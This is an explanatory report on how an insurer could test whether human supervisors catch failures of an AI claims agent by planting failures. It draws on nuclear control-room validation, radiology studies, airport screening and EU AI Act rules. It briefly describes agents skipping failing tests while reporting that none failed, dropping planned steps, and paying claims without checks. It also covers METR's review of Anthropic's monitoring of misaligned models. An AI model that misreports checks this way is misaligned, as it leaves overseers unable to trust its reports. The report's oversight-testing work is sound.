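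A link to a check doesn't show that the check was adequate. The agent that skipped the failing tests could truthfully report that no test had failed, so the display should show what the check covered, for example "12 tests passed, 3 skipped". It should place any confidence figure the agent states with the agent's explanation, because the figure is not evidence that somebody checked the result.

Warnings about departures from the plan need some filtering. Coding agents dropped more than a quarter of their planned steps, usually without any sign of harm, so supervisors would soon ignore a warning about each one. The insurer could instead compare the log with its own list of required steps, which would also catch an agent that never planned a fraud check.

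Nobody can open 21 of these reports a minute, so the main screen needs totals. It could show how many payments lack a fraud result, how many outcomes the agent reported without a supporting check, and how many claims it settled without opening the policy, with the individual reports one click away.

The wrong flood decisions might not affect any of these totals. An agent that misreads the new form can open the right policy, obtain a fraud result, pay the amount it decided on and report all of this accurately. Only the handler's independent check would catch the error.

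## Testing the display by planting failures

Every display proposed so far for the insurer depends on supervisors noticing what it shows. The insurer can test whether they do by planting failures among the normal work and recording how many the supervisors catch and how long they take.

Asking supervisors whether they like a display is easier than planting failures, but their confidence can rise without their accuracy improving. Before their coding experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. Several had not realised they had stopped checking properly until an output was plainly wrong, as when an AI cited an article that did not exist. Counting clicks is little better, because some interviewees described long exchanges in which they approved commands and asked for fixes without thinking about the content.

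The insurer can't look up a detection rate for its own case either. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most work on overseeing AI is either conceptual or based on controlled studies that use proxy measures and mostly artificial checking tasks.

### Choosing the failures

The failure table supplies the candidates. Crashes are tempting because they are easy to stage, but the test should concentrate on slow faults, partial faults and broken sensors. Suppose the bank lets the insurer cancel a payment for two hours after sending it. The list might include:

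| Planted failure | Kind | Right response | Time before harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on flood claims falls to 70% | Partial | Hold flood payments | Two hours |
| Errors on theft claims rise by half a point a week | Slow | Order extra checks of theft claims | Several weeks |
| The log stops and the screen keeps its last figures | Sensor | Hold flood claims and large payments | Two hours |
| The agent pays some claims without opening the policy | Omission | Hold those payments | Two hours |

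The planted failures should include omissions, because reviewers find them hard to see. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best reviewer caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven they all missed were pieces of information that Litvak had deleted. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted medical notes, reports a similar difficulty for clinicians, who have to notice that something is absent.

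The test team can insert a failure at two points. It can send made-up claims through a copy of the agent and then through the real monitoring software, which tests the whole chain from measurement to action. Or it can change only a figure on the screen, which is simpler but tests only whether supervisors notice the failure and act on it. This simpler test can miss the worst faults. At Three Mile Island, a tester who switched the valve light to "open" would probably have found that operators responded well, even though the real light could not show a stuck valve.

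### Four things to measure

The insurer needs the detection rate, the time to detection, the share of correct diagnoses and the number of false interventions.

Suppose the insurer plants the flood failure 20 times. Supervisors notice it 12 times after an average of 40 minutes, four times after an average of three hours (never under two), and four times not at all. They caught only 12 of the 20 within the two-hour limit, even though the detection rate is 80% and the average time for the failures they noticed is 75 minutes. The insurer should therefore report the share caught before the deadline and count late detections as misses. The agent makes about 15 wrong flood payments an hour, so each hour past the limit adds about 15 payments that the insurer can't cancel. At Three Mile Island, the operators stopped the leak at least four minutes after the water had dropped below the top of the core,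 but they would still have passed a test based only on whether they stopped it.

The deadline for detecting a failure depends on what the agent can do. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* lists making financial transactions, deleting data and sending messages as irreversible actions, which increase the need for real-time detection.

To test diagnosis, the supervisor writes down what is wrong before learning that the failure was planted. A test that measured only detection would have counted FirstEnergy's computer staff as successful because they noticed the failed server, even though they missed the frozen alarm program.

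False interventions have to be measured on ordinary days with no planted failure, because a supervisor who held all flood payments every morning would catch every flood failure but make the agent useless.

### What people do with planted errors in AI output

In *EduPanel* (2026), experts judged ratings of teaching videos by a system of three AI agents. Some of the ratings contained planted errors. The experts caught 44% of these and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They did better on larger errors:

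| Size of the planted error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 29% |
| 3 points | 41% |
| 4 points | 55% |

These experts would have looked nearly twice as good at catching errors on a test that used only four-point errors as on one that used only two-point errors. The insurer should therefore plant the smallest failure it is unwilling to miss, even if supervisors do badly on it.

The experts also rarely changed their own ratings, even though they could often tell that something was wrong with the AI's ratings. At the insurer, a supervisor could see "12 wrong of 40", agree that it looks bad and still let the payments continue. The test should record separately whether supervisors notice a failure and whether they act on it.

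*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how strongly a wrong suggestion can influence a specialist. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
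|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The AI was simulated and gave wrong suggestions far more often than a hospital would tolerate, so these figures can't be applied directly to practice. But they support having the insurer's handler decide the cases in the daily sample without seeing the agent's answer.

Human review can also work well. *For the record* cites a study in which review cut clinically significant errors in notes drafted by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A clinician who checks a note usually remembers the conversation, which may have given these reviewers an advantage over a supervisor at the insurer, who has never met the customer.

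### Rare failures and the planting rate

Experiments with pictures indicate how much rarity raises the miss rate. In 2005 the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to search cluttered pictures for tools. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

Habit may explain part of this. In 2007 Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found that people caught most of their misses when they could correct their last answer, which suggests they had been pressing "no" too quickly. In later work with harder pictures, a correction button did not remove the effect.

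The effect also appears among specialists doing their normal work. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 mammograms, 50 of them showing cancer, into a hospital's regular screening over nine months. Under 1% of all the cases the radiologists read showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. When radiologists read the same 100 cases in a separate session, where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

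This test used planted failures, once at a realistic rate and once at an inflated one. The miss rate measured with inflated failures was less than half the miss rate measured with realistic ones. The insurer would also underestimate its miss rate if it spent one afternoon showing its supervisors ten screens, five of them faulty.

### How nuclear regulators test a control room

The most detailed public procedure for this kind of test comes from nuclear power. In the NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711, 2012), the final trial of a control room is integrated system validation. Operator crews work through accidents and ordinary events on a realistic simulator, and the licence applicant compares their performance with criteria it set beforehand. The method draws on *Integrated System Validation* (1997), which O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues wrote for the NRC.

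The scenarios have to include failed sensors, failed automation, lost alarms or displays, night shifts, and sudden jumps from a quiet period to a busy one. The NRC tells applicants not to fill the test with scenarios that are easy to run, familiar from the textbook, or certain to end well. One scenario it suggests is a leak from a reactor's main loop into the separate water that makes steam, when the radiation monitors that would normally reveal the leak have failed. The other signs are slight changes in pressure and level, and each can be explained without a leak.

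Several of the other rules would suit the insurer:

- Nobody who worked on the design may run the test, although the testers can belong to the same company.
- The participants are people who do the job. They do not come from the design organisation, did not take part in earlier trials and were not picked for being good.
- Participants train until their performance is stable, but never on the test scenarios.
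- A pilot run with other people checks the test itself.
- Some measures decide whether the design passes, and others help to explain why a crew went wrong. The applicant has to fix any problem behind a failed pass measure before the design is accepted.

The NRC also warns that testers may give hints without meaning to, or score a crew generously because they expect the design to work. Participants may try harder because somebody is observing them. Applicants have to allow a margin of error because performance in the plant may vary more than it did in the test. They also have to write down how the test differed from real work, for example, that no manager was pressing the crew to keep the plant producing.

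According to *Development of a Tool Kit for Integrated System Validation*, the validation procedure takes a great deal of labour, and its criteria are so general that analysts are often confused in real cases. A plant can usually spare only a few crews, so validation is good at exposing serious design faults but can't establish that crews will miss fewer than 1% of failures.

### Freezing the simulation

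Counting detections doesn't show what a supervisor believed before the failure became obvious. Testers can measure that with the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which the engineer Mica Endsley developed in the 1980s. The tester freezes a simulation at a random moment, blanks the screens and asks the supervisor what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. The tester then checks the answers against the simulator's data.

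At the insurer, the questions could be "How many of the last 40 flood decisions were wrong?", "Is the log up to date?" and "What will happen to payments in the next hour if nobody acts?" Asking "Is the relief valve open?" ten minutes into a simulation of the Three Mile Island accident would have exposed the crew's mistake long before the core was in danger.

SAGAT needs a simulator because testers can't freeze a working reactor or 10,000 real claims. People can also learn from the questions what to look at, so the tester has to vary them. Endsley found that the pauses did not measurably change pilots' performance, but because the screen is blank during them, the test partly measures memory. A supervisor who has forgotten the exact error count but knows where to find it may be doing fine. The Situation Present Assessment Method instead leaves the display on and measures how quickly people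 answer. Neither method shows whether a supervisor who understands the problem will act on it.

### Fictional threats in airport luggage

Airports plant failures in live work with threat image projection, software that adds the X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. After pressing a button to report the threat, the screener sees a message that it was fictional. The screener also gets a message after missing one. This lets managers measure the detection rate during ordinary shifts without bringing weapons into the airport or slowing the queue much.

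The rate can still be misleading, because screeners who see the same library of images for months learn to recognise them, and some merged images look artificial, such as a knife that seems to pass through the side of a suitcase. A good score may therefore be weak evidence that a screener would spot a weapon that isn't in the library. Each screener also sees few fictional threats a day, so a fair estimate of one person's rate takes months.

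The fictional threats also make targets more common. This probably makes screeners more alert, but the measured rate then applies only while the planting continues. If the insurer plants failures for three months and stops, its supervisors may then do worse than they did in the test.

### How many planted failures are enough

Suppose supervisors catch all 30 planted failures. Their true miss rate may still be well above zero, because people who miss one failure in 20 have about a 21% chance of catching 30 in a row. The highest miss rate *m* that is compatible with *n* successes and no misses, at 95% confidence, solves

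(1 − *m*)^*n* = 0.05, so *m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 30 failures, this gives 9.5%. A quick approximation is 3/*n*. A single miss makes a strong claim much harder to support:

| Planted | Missed | True miss rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 30 | 3 | 24% |
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 473 | 1 | 1.0% |

Comparing two displays also takes many tests. If supervisors catch 60% of failures with the old display and 80% with the new one, the insurer needs to plant about 80 failures on each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

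The formula treats each planted failure as an independent trial. If the same two supervisors face all 299, the result describes those two people and may not hold for their replacements.

Planting failures at a realistic rate makes a large sample slow to collect. If the insurer plants one system-wide failure every two weeks, it needs about 14 months to reach 30 and more than 11 years to reach 299. It can test small failures faster because the supervisors already check 96 alerts a day. Adding three made-up claims with known errors each day would hardly change the mix and would produce 299 tests in 100 working days. For system-wide failures, the insurer could use frequent simulator sessions to find design faults and a few rare, live plants to learn how much better supervisors do in the simulator than in live work. It shouldn't claim a 1% miss rate for those failures. If it can't tolerate a 9.5%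 miss rate, software should hold the payments without waiting for a supervisor.

### When a test gives the wrong answer

A test on an announced date mostly measures how people behave on test days. Staff should know that the insurer plants failures, because secret tests would damage trust, but they should not know when, how often or which kind. An experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026) shows that even knowing the rate can change how much a reviewer checks, although the reviewer was an AI model. The model checked financial statements for planted errors and looked up more figures when its instructions gave a higher error rate.

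In that experiment, looking up every line of a statement took 27 minutes, and an escaped error wasted ten hours, or 600 minutes. A full check saved time only if more than 4.5% (27/600) of the statements contained an error. A supervisor who skips some checks on a reliable system may be making the same calculation, so a low detection rate sometimes means that the insurer has given people too little time.

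The reviewer's tool also had an unplanned fault, an invisible character in three company names that made every lookup for them fail. The experimenters discovered this only during the run. A pilot is the best protection against recording such faults as human misses.

Supervisors can spot made-up claims by round amounts or customers called "Test". Old claims with a few changed details are more convincing. Supervisors will also warn each other, so the same failure should not reach both of them in the same week. If managers use the results to rank people, supervisors will start looking for planted failures and neglect their other work. The insurer learns more if, after each miss, it first checks whether the display was at fault.

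Passing the test is evidence only about the kinds of failure that were planted. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* points out that nobody can list every sequence of actions open to a flexible agent, or every way it might fail. Replaying real incidents from other companies helps a little, because the insurer's own designers did not choose them.

### Keeping planted failures harmless

A planted failure must never reach a customer. A made-up claim needs a hidden label that makes the payment software block it, and the insurer should test that block before planting anything. The supervisor's response can also do harm, since an order to hold all flood payments because of a planted failure would make 50 real customers an hour wait. Software should intercept that order, record it as a success and tell the supervisor at once that the failure was a test.

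A planted figure, such as an invented accuracy of 70%, can also hide the real one while it is on the screen, so a second person has to monitor the real data during the test and be able to end it immediately. Afterwards, the insurer has to remove the made-up claims from its drift charts and its count of unaccounted-for claims, or they will set off false alarms.

The last risk is that supervisors will dismiss a real failure as a test. If the insurer plants 24 system-wide failures a year and has three real ones, a supervisor who assumes each failure is a test will be right nearly nine times in ten. Supervisors therefore have to respond fully every time, and only the software should reveal whether the failure was real, after they have responded.

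### What an assessor can ask for

A regulator, an auditor or a large customer may have to decide whether to believe an insurer's claim that its supervisors catch failures. In the European Union, the legal basis for this question is Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, detect and deal with anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

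Article 14 does not apply yet. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the high-risk obligations for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, take effect on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover (Annex I). The insurer's flood claims are probably outside both groups, since the insurance uses in Annex III are risk assessment and pricing for life and health cover.

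The article sets no detection rate and prescribes no planted-failure test. But Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds they define in advance, and a provider could include the supervisors' miss rate among those metrics. An assessor who wants a more specific procedure can borrow from NUREG-0711, from ISO 11064-7 on evaluating control centres, or from ISA-18.2 for alarms.

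A recent review of Anthropic shows how hard it is to judge claims about monitoring from documents. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, was low. An appendix to its *Risk Report* (2026) describes how the company monitors its internal use of AI, how it evaluates those monitors and what their limitations are. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assesses Anthropic's argument. The reviewers' only evidence was the internal version of the report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing.

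Jurkovic and colleagues thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even METR's reviewers had no opportunity to plant a failure and see whether the monitors caught it.

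Access has since improved. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published five days before the review, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and wrote that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. But better access for the assessor doesn't always give the public more evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covered a different question, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could share its main conclusions and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know what is missing but have to trust METR's judgement of it.

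Results from planted failures may be easier to publish, because "supervisors caught 27 of 30" gives away little about how a product works. A list of the three misses could help an attacker, so that part might have to stay with the assessor. At the insurer, an assessor could reasonably ask for:

- the planted failures, who chose them, and which rows of the failure table they leave out
- every result, including abandoned tests, with the highest miss rate that the numbers allow
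- detection times next to the time available before harm
- false interventions on ordinary days
- any change to the display, the model or the staff since the test
- permission to plant a few failures of the assessor's own choosing, without notice

The last request is worth insisting on because the designers can't prepare for those particular failures. Even a handful of them can disprove a claim that the miss rate is low, though they can't prove it. If supervisors missed only 1% of failures, they would have about a one in a thousand chance of missing two or more out of five.
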